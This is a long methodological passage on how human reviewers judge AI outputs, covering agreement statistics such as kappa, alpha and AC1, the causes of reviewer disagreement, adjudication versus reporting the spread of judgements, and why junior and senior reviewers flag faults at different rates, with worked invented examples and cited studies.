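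Twenty junior reviewers read 1,000 answers, with five reviewers per answer. They flagged a serious fault in 9.5% of reviews (95% range 7% to 12%), and individual reviewers' rates ran from 2% to 20%. Of the 1,000 answers, 30.0% received at least one flag and 5.1% received flags from a majority of their reviewers. In tests on answers with known faults, junior reviewers had an average sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 95%. Correcting for these gives an estimated fault rate of 10% (about 5% to 15%, before allowing for uncertainty in the test results).

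## Measuring disagreement and deciding what to do with it

If two reviewers each flag 5% of a model's answers, they may have flagged the same answers or entirely different ones. The flag rate is the same either way, but the team knows which answers to fix only if the reviewers flagged the same ones. Researchers therefore report how much their reviewers agreed. The common measures of agreement can give very different results for the same reviews, and none of them shows why people disagreed.

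### Measures of agreement

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, check a new invented set of 1,000 answers:

| Invented reviews | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 30 |
| A passes | 30 | 920 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two reviewers gave the same judgement, which here is (20 + 920) ÷ 1,000, or 94%. It doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two people who each flagged 5% of the answers at random would still agree on most of them, because both would pass nearly everything.

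Cohen's kappa does allow for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, gives the formula:

> kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means how often A and B would agree if they kept their own flag rates but flagged answers at random. They would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 of the answers and both pass 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

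Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two judgements drawn at random from everybody's pooled judgements would differ. For A and B this is 9.5%, so alpha is 1 − (6 ÷ 9.5), also 0.37. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, with rating scales and with missing reviews, so it suits a crowd in which nobody reads every output.

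Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different figure for chance. For a yes-or-no flag it is:

> chance agreement = 2 × flag rate × (1 − flag rate)

AC1 is based on the assumption that people agree by chance only when they are guessing, and guess less when almost every output belongs in the same category. For A and B, chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or 0.93.

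Agreement on flags alone leaves out the answers that both reviewers passed. Reviewers A and B raised 100 flags between them, and 40 of those were on answers that the other also flagged, so their agreement on flags is 40%.

### Why rare flags pull the measures apart

These measures differ so much because flags are rare. If A and B had flagged half of the answers and still disagreed about 60, the measures would have been close together:

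| Measure | 5% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on flags | 40% | 94% |

When two reviewers have the same flag rate, the chance agreement values used in kappa and AC1 add up to 100%. Both are 50% when each reviewer flags half the outputs. As flags become rarer, kappa's value rises towards 100% and AC1's falls towards zero.

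Researchers often call high raw agreement with low kappa a paradox, and some use AC1 to avoid it. But AC1 can be high even when the flags are worthless. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even if some reviewers classify at random. If two people each flagged 5% of the answers blindly, their AC1 would be 0.90 and their kappa zero, and when one flagged an answer, the other would have flagged it only 5% of the time. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair kappa.

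Kappa has weaknesses too. If one reviewer passes everything, kappa is zero however few flags the other raises. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 because one annotator had put every item in the most common category. Kappa also depends on how common faults are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, two of the invented senior reviewers would have a kappa of 0.62 if 10% of answers were faulty but only 0.22 if 1% were. Kappa would fall because a larger share of their flags would be false alarms, not because they had become less careful.

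Rare categories can also cause a real task with higher percentage agreement to have a lower alpha. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people classify texts from 14 political science studies. On one task the three agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was 0.37. On another they agreed 72% of the time, and alpha was slightly higher, at 0.41.

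The original table of four counts is the safest thing to report, because readers can calculate any measure from it. Raw agreement, kappa or alpha, and agreement on flags are a useful summary. AC1 can go beside them but should not replace them. Each figure also needs a range. Between them, A and B flagged only 80 of the 1,000 answers, so the 95% ranges are wide, at about 0.24 to 0.49 for kappa and 27% to 51% for agreement on flags.

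Verbal labels for agreement scores add little. Many papers call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using those labels for AC1, because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable.

### A safety review with high AC1 and almost no agreement

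A study of an app that rewrites medical notes for patients shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, Lamb (2026) asked 15 health professionals, four of them medical writers, to check the same ten AI explanations for anything unsafe or misleading. Raw agreement was 78.1% and AC1 was 0.72, which Lamb describes as substantial.

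The reviewers raised a safety concern in 19 of 150 reviews (12.7%). If they had assigned those flags at random, they would have agreed about 77.9% of the time. Lamb's figures imply a kappa of only about 0.01, meaning that the reviewers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. When one reviewer flagged an explanation, the chance that another had also flagged it was about 14%, slightly above the overall flag rate.

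Nine of the ten explanations received at least one flag, but none received more than five from the 15 reviewers. The any-flag rate is therefore 90% and the majority rate is zero. Lamb's headline result is that reviewers judged 87.3% of explanations clinically safe, but that figure is a percentage of reviews, not of explanations.

Lamb also reports low values on another measure of reliability, for the reviewers' ratings of qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The paper attributes them to the explanations being uniformly good, which left reviewers few real differences to agree about. That may be right, and it could apply to the safety question too. If so, the study can't show whether these reviewers could tell a safe explanation from an unsafe one. Adding a few explanations with known dangerous errors would have tested that.

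### Slips and unclear instructions

Reviewers disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest is a slip, as when a reviewer overlooks a sentence or clicks the wrong button. To check for slips, a team can wait a few weeks and then give reviewers some outputs they have already reviewed, without telling them which ones. A and B disagreed on 6% of the answers. If A changed her mind on about 6% at a second reading, inconsistency alone could explain their disagreement. If she changed her mind on only 1%, there must be a more lasting difference between her and B.

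A reviewer who judges the same item differently the second time has not always been careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) studied one expert who repeatedly divided the same text into segments and labelled them. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places each time but changed the labels, sometimes where more than one reading was legitimate. It therefore helps to show the reviewer both judgements and ask whether either was a mistake.

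In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer, then judged whether their own and each other's answers were valid. Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers removed answers that the annotators themselves rejected, and to 0.69 after the annotators had checked one another's. Some increase was inevitable, because removing rejected answers removes disagreement. But the first rise suggests that much of the apparent difference of opinion was error that people would admit to.

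Unclear instructions produce disagreement even among careful people. A team can test for this by rewriting the instructions and having people review the same outputs again. Nakamura and colleagues did this for a task in which three people judged whether presidential advisers were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. After they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

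The three people were the researchers who had written the new rules, and they had already seen the texts, so their improvement probably overstates what a crowd would gain. However, most of the recent AI models in the study also agreed more with the people under the new instructions, and the models had no memory of the first round. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complicated, and some crowd workers might have the same difficulty.

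Unclear wording may also have contributed to low agreement about harm in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues, 2026). Five specialists rated chatbots' answers about bone stress injuries, and the researchers measured agreement with AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when ratings are close. Agreement was 0.84 for accuracy but only 0.29 for harm, the lowest of the seven qualities rated.

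Gandini and colleagues explain that judging harm depends on the clinical situation and on each specialist's view of risk. A doctor treating professional athletes may accept an early return to running that another would consider dangerous. That is plausible, but the scale may also have confused the specialists. It ran from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"), and the quality being rated was called "harm", so a specialist could have given a harmless answer either a 5 for being safe or a 1 for causing little harm. Most probably chose the first reading, since the median scores were high. Asking "Could this answer injure a patient who followed it?" would have ruled out the second reading.

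### Outputs that are hard to judge

People who understand the instructions and read carefully still disagree about some outputs. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with five political scientists who specialised in the subjects of two of the tasks. For each task they chose ten easy texts, on which 13 AI models mostly agreed, and ten hard ones, on which the models were most divided. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the easy texts and 60% on the hard ones. Agreement among the three researchers themselves fell by the same amount.

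Two people answering a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would agree half the time, so 60% is low for specialists. The test covered only 40 texts, all extreme cases, and most texts probably fall between those extremes. Still, the result suggests that hiring experts won't settle every dispute, and that checking where AI models disagree is an inexpensive way to find outputs that need more human attention.

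A question can be hard to answer even when the output is simple. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts answered 21 questions about how supportively one person had responded to another's troubles. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the question, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings. Median agreement was high on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76), but low on whether the response communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29).

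The experts could point to advice or a question in the text, but they had to infer whether a reply conveyed understanding, and reasonable people can draw that inference differently. Still, in one of the four sets of conversations, no expert called a response dismissive when another thought it validated the person's emotions or demonstrated understanding. At least one crowd worker, however, saw validation or understanding in 48% of the responses that the experts judged dismissive. Some of the crowd's disagreement therefore seems to have come from misunderstanding the categories.

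Discussion can help a team find out whether reviewers disagreed because an output is hard to judge or because someone made a slip. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people independently rated the difficulty of each of 900 test questions, then discussed every question on which their ratings were two or more points apart until they reached a consensus. If a reviewer changes their mind as soon as someone points out a sentence they missed, the cause was a slip, but if everyone agrees that the output could go either way, it is hard to judge. The team should record the original judgements before the discussion, because people may also give way to whoever is most senior or most stubborn.

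### Different standards held for good reasons

Discussion may also show that reviewers understand each other and still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It was between 0.09 and 0.30, below 0.40, a common minimum.

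The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Their ratings also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which careless clicking would not produce. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background. If a response urged someone to call a crisis line immediately, the first psychiatrist might consider it responsible, while the second might think it likely to end the conversation.

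Three people are too few to show how common these views are, and people can invent principles afterwards to explain their scores. But averaging the scores would hide the disagreement. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, the same as if both had found it mediocre.

A team with a larger pool can compare groups of reviewers who read the same outputs. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) designed DICES, the set of chatbot safety ratings mentioned earlier, for this purpose. They chose the 350 conversations from exchanges in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They balanced their American raters by age and ethnicity, and removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, leaving 104.

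Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from these ratings. A user tells the chatbot, "let's look for the lynching tree", and it cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap, which would mean that the Black raters recognised a danger that some of the others missed or took less seriously.

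The groups contained only 23 and 25 people, and the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate their point. Among 350 conversations, some large gaps would appear by chance. A fair comparison requires looking for a pattern across many outputs. Homan and colleagues did this by fitting a statistical model to the whole dataset and 990 further conversations. They found that ethnicity, gender and age affected ratings in combination. The effect of gender, for example, differed between ethnic groups. Some of their groups were very small, such as the ten Indigenous raters.

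Broad categories can hide these differences. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) studied safety ratings of AI-generated images, using an index that is above 1 when members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. The index was 1.03 for Generation Z as a whole but 1.38 for its Black members. A team that compared reviewers only by age would have missed this stronger agreement. Teams can also group reviewers by seniority, which can reflect skill as well as standards.

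Even with DICES, researchers can't fully separate conviction from error. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by checking who disagreed with others unusually often, then examined those people's responses by hand before removing anyone. Without the manual check, they might have excluded people for holding a minority view. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

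### The case for one adjudicated answer

In adjudication, another reviewer or a panel examines the conflicting reviews and settles on one answer. This makes sense when the question has a right answer. For example, the heating grant closes on 31 March, and a model's answer that omits the date is faulty however many reviewers notice. If one of five reviewers flags the omission, reporting that 20% of people consider the answer faulty would be misleading, because the other four missed the fault.

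Shared rules can also give experts a common basis for deciding. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes AI-generated images that five experts rated for safety under written guidelines. On average, about four of the five gave the same rating. A company that needs to know whether outputs break its policy has good reason to prefer such experts to the general public.

The main objection to adjudication is that an adjudicator is only another reviewer, whose opinion the team then records as fact. On the hard political texts, choosing a different specialist would often have changed the answer. Experts may also be the wrong judges. For six of Kumar and colleagues' questions, the people who received support had also rated how it made them feel. Crowd workers' ratings matched the recipients' better than the experts' did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The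 researchers warn that crowd workers and recipients may have agreed because both rated generously. Still, if the aim is to find out whether people feel supported, expert adjudication could make the results worse.

Adjudicators can reduce this problem by giving a written reason that refers to the instructions, and by being free to leave a case unresolved. They should not see the reviewers' names or ranks.

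### The case for keeping the spread

Keeping the spread means reporting how many people, and which people, gave each judgement. This preserves the judgements of minorities who may know something the majority doesn't. If a pool were 90% White and 10% Black, and its members judged the lynching conversation as the DICES raters did, only 39% would call it unsafe, so a majority vote would pass it. Dawid and Skene's model carries the same risk.

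The spread also shows a developer where a single answer would be unreliable. A majority vote flags an output whether 51% or 99% of reviewers flagged it, but an output at 51% might pass if the team repeated the review.

A spread of judgements can give mistakes the same weight as considered opinions. In the *VariErr NLI* study, annotators later rejected many of their own answers that had looked like legitimate variation. The spread also depends on whom the team recruits, so a 60–40 split in one crowd does not show how the public would divide. Somebody still has to decide whether to change the model. A developer could use the spread as an excuse, by describing a missed deadline as a matter of opinion.

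The DICES researchers' in-house experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on the safety of 34% of the conversations. Of all the conversations, 30% were judged unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd. The crowd may have missed violations that the experts were trained to see, or the company's policy may have been stricter than most people would want. A developer should use the experts' labels to check compliance with the policy, and the crowd's ratings, divided by group, to decide whether the policy suits its users.

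| Decision | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| How often answers contain wrong or missing facts | One adjudicated answer |
| Which faults to list in seeded outputs | One adjudicated answer, leaving out disputed outputs |
| Whether answers follow a written policy | One adjudicated answer, with a count of unresolved cases |
| Whether a joke or tone offends users | The spread, by group |
| Whether the policy itself is too strict | The spread, by group, beside the experts' answers |
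| Whether a possible serious harm should delay a release | The spread to find the danger, then an accountable decision |

The team should set a rule for handling reports of serious harm before the review starts. For example, it could send an output to experts if any reviewer gives a credible account of serious harm, even if most reviewers passed it. Waiting for a majority to flag the output would be too risky, but if any flag could block a release, one careless reviewer could stop it.

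A team can usually adjudicate disagreements and still keep the original reviews. Suppose reviewers A and B both flag 20 of 1,000 answers and disagree on another 60. A panel examines those 60 and decides that 25 are faulty, 20 are sound and 15 could reasonably go either way. That makes 45 clearly faulty answers in total. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range in such cases, by counting all the ambiguous items first as sound and then as faulty. Here the fault rate would be between 4.5% and 6.0%.

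This range assumes that A and B were right whenever they agreed. Adjudicating only the disputed answers saves work, but it can't correct a false alarm that both raised or find a fault that both missed. The panel should therefore also check a random sample of the answers A and B agreed on, including some of the 920 that neither flagged.

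## Why junior and senior reviewers flag at different rates

The invented junior reviewers flag 9.5% of the answers they read and the seniors flag 9.8%, but only 53% of the juniors' flags are right, compared with 82% of the seniors'. Reviewers with similar flag rates can therefore differ widely in ability. Two reviewers can also be equally good at recognising faults but flag at very different rates, because one of them objects on weaker evidence. To understand how juniors and seniors differ, a team has to measure ability and the threshold for flagging separately.

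### Separating ability from threshold

Signal detection theory offers a way to explain why reviewers flag at different rates. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty outputs give more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, because some sound outputs look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer flags every output whose evidence exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, the amounts of evidence from sound and faulty outputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

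Ability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the point where the reviewer starts flagging. The formulas are:

> d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

> c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842, z(0.05) is −1.645 and z(0.02) is −2.054. Someone who flags at random has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive for a reviewer who leans towards passing outputs and negative for one who leans towards flagging them.

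For the juniors, d′ is 0 + 1.645, or 1.64, and c is half of that, 0.82. For the seniors, d′ is 0.842 + 2.054, or 2.90, and c is 0.61. Now add a reviewer with the juniors' ability but a threshold of 0.50:

| Invented reviewer | d′ | c | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reviews flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1.64 | 0.82 | 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 53% |
| Junior with a lower threshold | 1.64 | 0.50 | 63% | 91% | 14.6% | 43% |
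| Senior | 2.90 | 0.61 | 80% | 98% | 9.8% | 82% |

The reviewer with the lower threshold flags about 50% more answers than an ordinary junior and catches more faults, but is no better at telling faulty answers from sound ones. We therefore can't tell from flag rates alone whether two reviewers are equally able.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using this theory to study people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. They point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well people detect unfairness. (They also use the word "sensitivity" for what is called d′ here.)

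Data from real reviewers can show both patterns at once. In *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, a junior, a mid-career and a senior radiologist judged whether 604 lymph nodes from rectal cancer patients were malignant. Pathology results showed that 306 of them were. The counts in the paper give these values:

| Radiologist | Nodes called malignant | Of those, really malignant | d′ | c |
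|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 26% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Mid-career | 42% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Senior | 22% | 89% | 1.37 | 0.96 |

The junior and mid-career radiologists had about the same ability, but the mid-career one called far more nodes malignant. The junior and senior radiologists called similar numbers of nodes malignant, although the senior's d′ was twice the junior's. With only one radiologist at each level, these could be personal differences unrelated to rank.

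### How ability affects the threshold

A sensible reviewer takes their own ability into account when deciding how readily to flag. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of their mistakes as low as possible should use this threshold:

> c = ln[(sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

In the invented example, there are nine sound answers for every faulty one. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the juniors should flag 4.4% of answers and the seniors 8.8%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps because people lose money they need, the juniors should flag 42% and the seniors only 20%. The order reverses because the juniors find many more answers doubtful. They should pass most of those answers when the two errors are equally bad and flag most of them when a miss is much worse.

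Both groups here want the same thing but flag at different rates, and which group flags more depends on how bad each kind of error is. The rates alone therefore don't show that one group cares more about safety. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, make a related point about doctors, judges and teachers who decide similar cases differently. They criticize standard methods for assuming that such differences come only from preferences. They allow for differences in skill as well, and show that an analyst can partly separate the two if cases are assigned to people almost at random.

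### What studies of junior and senior reviewers have found

Most studies that compare ranks come from medicine and ask doctors to rate AI answers on a scale. Their results conflict.

In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), seven radiology residents rated two AI models' answers to 27 questions. The four second-year residents gave an average rating of 4.15 out of 5 and the three more advanced residents gave 4.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. For one of the models, ChatGPT-o1, the second-year residents gave significantly higher ratings (3.81 against 3.63, P = 0.02).

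That last result is weaker than it looks. The test that the researchers used can't give a P value below about 0.06 when comparing four people with three, even if every junior is more generous than every senior. The researchers must have compared sets of ratings instead of people, so one or two lenient juniors could have produced the difference.

Long, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, asked five consultants and ten trainees to rate a diagnostic system's output for 74 patients. The consultants gave higher scores on all three scales, including 4.39 out of 5 for diagnostic precision, compared with the trainees' 3.51. Long and colleagues say this is consistent with experienced doctors applying more stringent criteria, but stricter reviewers would have given lower scores.

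The consultants may have been better at recognising a correct output. Every doctor made their own diagnosis before seeing the system's. The consultants were right 94.6% of the time, the trainees 73.5% and the system 85.1%. If their mistakes were unrelated, a consultant and the system would both be right in about 81% of cases, and a trainee and the system in about 63%. A trainee with the wrong diagnosis might mark down a correct output because it disagreed with their own. The researchers could test this by comparing the ratings trainees gave when their own diagnosis was right with those they gave when it was wrong.

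The difference can also change direction within one study, which a single rating of overall quality would conceal. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, Fabi, Egli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 67 clinicians about ChatGPT's advice on six invented patients with chronic swelling. The 33 residents rated its diagnostic accuracy higher than the 24 board-certified doctors did (7.7 against 6.8 out of 9), but rated it lower on how clearly it indicated its sources (2.5 against 4.0).

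*Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* compared how doctors of different ranks read the same chest X-rays. Qualified radiologists and radiology residents reported fluid around the lungs more often than residents from other departments did. But both groups of residents suspected pneumonia in the right lung more often than the qualified radiologists did. Whether senior reviewers flag more than junior ones may therefore depend on the type of fault.

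Other studies found little difference, but their designs could easily have missed one. *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* reports no significant differences between board-certified surgeons' and residents' ratings of answers about hand surgery. The study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 to 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so it might have missed a gap as large as the one in the hip study.

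In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), 52 physicians ranked two AI answers and a doctor's answer to patients' questions. Physicians at every level of experience preferred the AI answers on average, but the study did not test the differences between levels. Rankings also can't show whether physicians differ in how bad an answer must be before they flag it, because a strict physician who dislikes all three answers and a lenient one who likes them all must both rank them first to third.

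### Depth of expertise

Rank is only a rough guide to how much someone knows about a particular output. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) looked at expertise more directly by varying how well people knew the subject. They hired five people with research degrees to compare long reports written by AI research tools, and checked how often the reviewers' preferences matched an AI judge's.

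In one part of the study, four of the five reviewers evaluated answers to existing questions they had picked as within or near their field. In another, all five wrote new questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research. Agreement with the AI judge was 65.0% for the near-expert questions and 57.3% for the deep-expert questions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge is closer to a near-expert than to a deep expert.

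The same four people took part in both parts, so differences in strictness between people probably don't explain the drop. However, the questions changed along with the level of expertise, and the researchers had to replace one of the research tools. The study also had only 60 near-expert comparisons and 75 deep-expert ones. Even if every comparison were independent, the 7.7-point gap would have a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain it.

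People with more expertise agreed with the AI judge more often on the narrower question of which paragraphs were irrelevant. Their results matched the judge's 43.3% of the time in the near-expert part and 54.7% in the deep-expert part. These results are a reason to test an AI judge against the kind of expert it is supposed to replace, but they don't establish how expertise changes people's flags.

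### How few seniors there are

| Study | Less experienced reviewers | More experienced reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Eminovic and colleagues | 4 second-year residents | 3 later-year residents |
| Long and colleagues | 10 trainees | 5 consultants |
| Brooks and colleagues | 28 with under 5 years in practice | 9 with over 15 years |
| Fabi and colleagues | 33 residents | 24 board-certified doctors |

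Having each reviewer rate more outputs does not make up for having so few reviewers. Suppose that reviewers' flag rates within each rank have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the invented example. If three seniors and four juniors each read thousands of answers, the gap between the two groups would still have a standard error of 3.8 points, so it would have to exceed about 7.5 points before the team could rule out chance. With 24 seniors and 33 juniors, a gap of about 2.6 points would be enough.

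The study of AI-written hypotheses, which was much larger than those in the table, found a gap of 0.16 points between the least and most cited scientists. None of the studies in the table could have detected a gap that small. The code-review experiment at Microsoft was also large, but it mainly tested the effect of the author's rank, not the reviewer's. Junior and senior lawyers or content moderators may also differ in other ways than junior and senior doctors do.

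### Possible causes

Differences in knowledge are the best-supported explanation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels, tried to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. Without help, doctors who had recently finished their basic training performed significantly differently from blood specialists, as did fully qualified doctors from other specialties. This suggests that knowledge of the subject mattered more than rank. After the doctors saw a language model's suggested diagnoses, no significant differences remained, but seven doctors per level is too few to prove that the gap had closed completely.

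Higher rank does not always mean more knowledge. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* compared doctors' answers to 50 questions about breast cancer. Attending physicians and residents had the same average score, 2.64, while fellows, who rank between them, scored 2.44. None of these differences was significant.

Senior and junior reviewers may also notice the same things but judge them by different standards. The residents' low ratings for ChatGPT's sources could be an example. Fabi and colleagues suggest that residents may have expected explicit citations, used the scale differently, or failed to recognise sources that an experienced doctor could infer. They acknowledge that their study design can't distinguish between these explanations.

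A clear written standard might reduce differences between junior and senior reviewers. In *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, 15 urology residents and six attending urologists used a fixed scheme to grade 68 descriptions of surgical complications. The median resident matched the reference grade exactly in 74% of cases and the median attending in 70%, and agreement had no clear link with years in practice. This doesn't prove that the scheme removed a gap, because the grading may have required little experience.

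Experienced reviewers may have a better sense of what matters in practice. A senior benefits adviser might know that the council always rejects late applications for the heating grant, and flag a missing deadline that a junior considers a minor detail. If the council usually accepted late forms, the adviser might ignore the omission. The most cited scientists' reluctance to adopt AI-written hypotheses may reflect a similar concern with usefulness, but they may also have been less open to new ideas in general.

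Some juniors may see a fault and lack the confidence to object. Long and colleagues found that consultants were more confident in their own diagnoses than trainees were (92% against 75% on average), but this did not measure their willingness to criticise. Hwang and colleagues came closer to testing the idea by showing people the AI judge's reasons whenever it had disagreed with them about relevance. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. But near-experts may have been right to switch, because they knew less about the topic.

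Even experts don't always act on a problem they have noticed. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, slightly more than the 17% in cases where the AI was right. Counting only revised ratings would therefore understate how many errors the experts noticed.

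Too little time can also stop people from noticing problems in an AI system, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Senior reviewers are often busier than junior ones, so they might skim. Skimming can't explain the ratings in the hip study, though, because consultants and trainees both averaged 212 seconds a case.

Studies disagree about whether junior or senior clinicians are more wary of AI. In Fabi and colleagues' study, residents, whose average age was 28, trusted ChatGPT more than board-certified doctors did (6.5 against 5.4 out of 9). But in *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, a survey of 319 clinicians, mostly gastroenterologists, the least experienced saw the most risk in medical AI, with an average risk score of 4.58 against 3.51 for the most senior. In the emissions experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and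 raised more false alarms. Attitudes to AI could therefore plausibly raise juniors' flag rates in one field and lower them in another.

Finally, seniors may flag more because they receive harder outputs. In ordinary work, juniors commonly pass difficult cases up to them. The hip system was correct on 94.4% of easy cases and 46.2% of complex ones. If trainees had checked only the easy cases and consultants only the complex ones, and both had flagged every error and nothing else, trainees would have flagged about 6% and consultants about 54%, entirely because of how the cases were assigned.

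### Telling the causes apart

The team should assign outputs at random and have juniors and seniors read a shared set, to rule out differences in difficulty. If the gap disappears, the earlier assignment caused it. If it remains, the team needs seeded outputs (covered in the next section) to measure each group's sensitivity and specificity, and can then calculate d′ and c from them.

Small seeded sets cause a technical problem. A reviewer who catches all five faults has a sensitivity of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common remedy, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs:

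> corrected sensitivity = (faults caught + 0.5) ÷ (faulty outputs + 1)

The same correction applies to false alarms. A reviewer who catches five faults out of five and wrongly flags none of 45 sound outputs then has a d′ of about 3.7. The correction keeps d′ finite, but the estimate is still imprecise. Even with 50 faulty and 50 sound seeded outputs, a hypothetical junior's d′ would have a standard error of about 0.35. That is precise enough to tell a typical junior from a typical senior, but not to rank the juniors.

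A mixed model analyses all the seeded reviews together:

> z(chance of a flag) = a + b × fault + s × senior + t × fault × senior + reviewer effect + output effect

Here "fault" is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one, and "senior" is 1 for a senior reviewer and 0 for a junior. If reviewers of the same rank were identical and all faults were equally hard to find, the reviewer and output effects would be zero. The coefficients for the invented reviewers would then be a = −1.64, b = 1.64, s = −0.41 and t = 1.25. The juniors' d′ is b, and the seniors' is b + t. s is negative because seniors are less likely to flag a sound output.

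In real data, the reviewer effects stop one unusual senior's 500 reviews from counting as 500 separate pieces of evidence about seniors. The output effects account for some outputs being harder than others. Eminovic and colleagues used a model with both effects to compare the two AI systems, but not to compare junior with senior residents, where it would have been just as useful.

Many-facet Rasch measurement is a related method that researchers developed for examiners who mark with different severity. It is useful when reviewers give scores instead of flags. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that people and AI models rated from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

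> ln(chance of score k + 1 ÷ chance of score k) = summary's quality − rater's severity − dimension's severity − difficulty of moving from k to k + 1

If raters' assignments overlap, estimating these quantities together can show whether a rater gave low scores because they were severe or because they received poor summaries. The team should define "severe", because its meaning can vary. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the method on hate speech, a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. In a review of AI outputs, readers would probably expect a severe reviewer to flag more.

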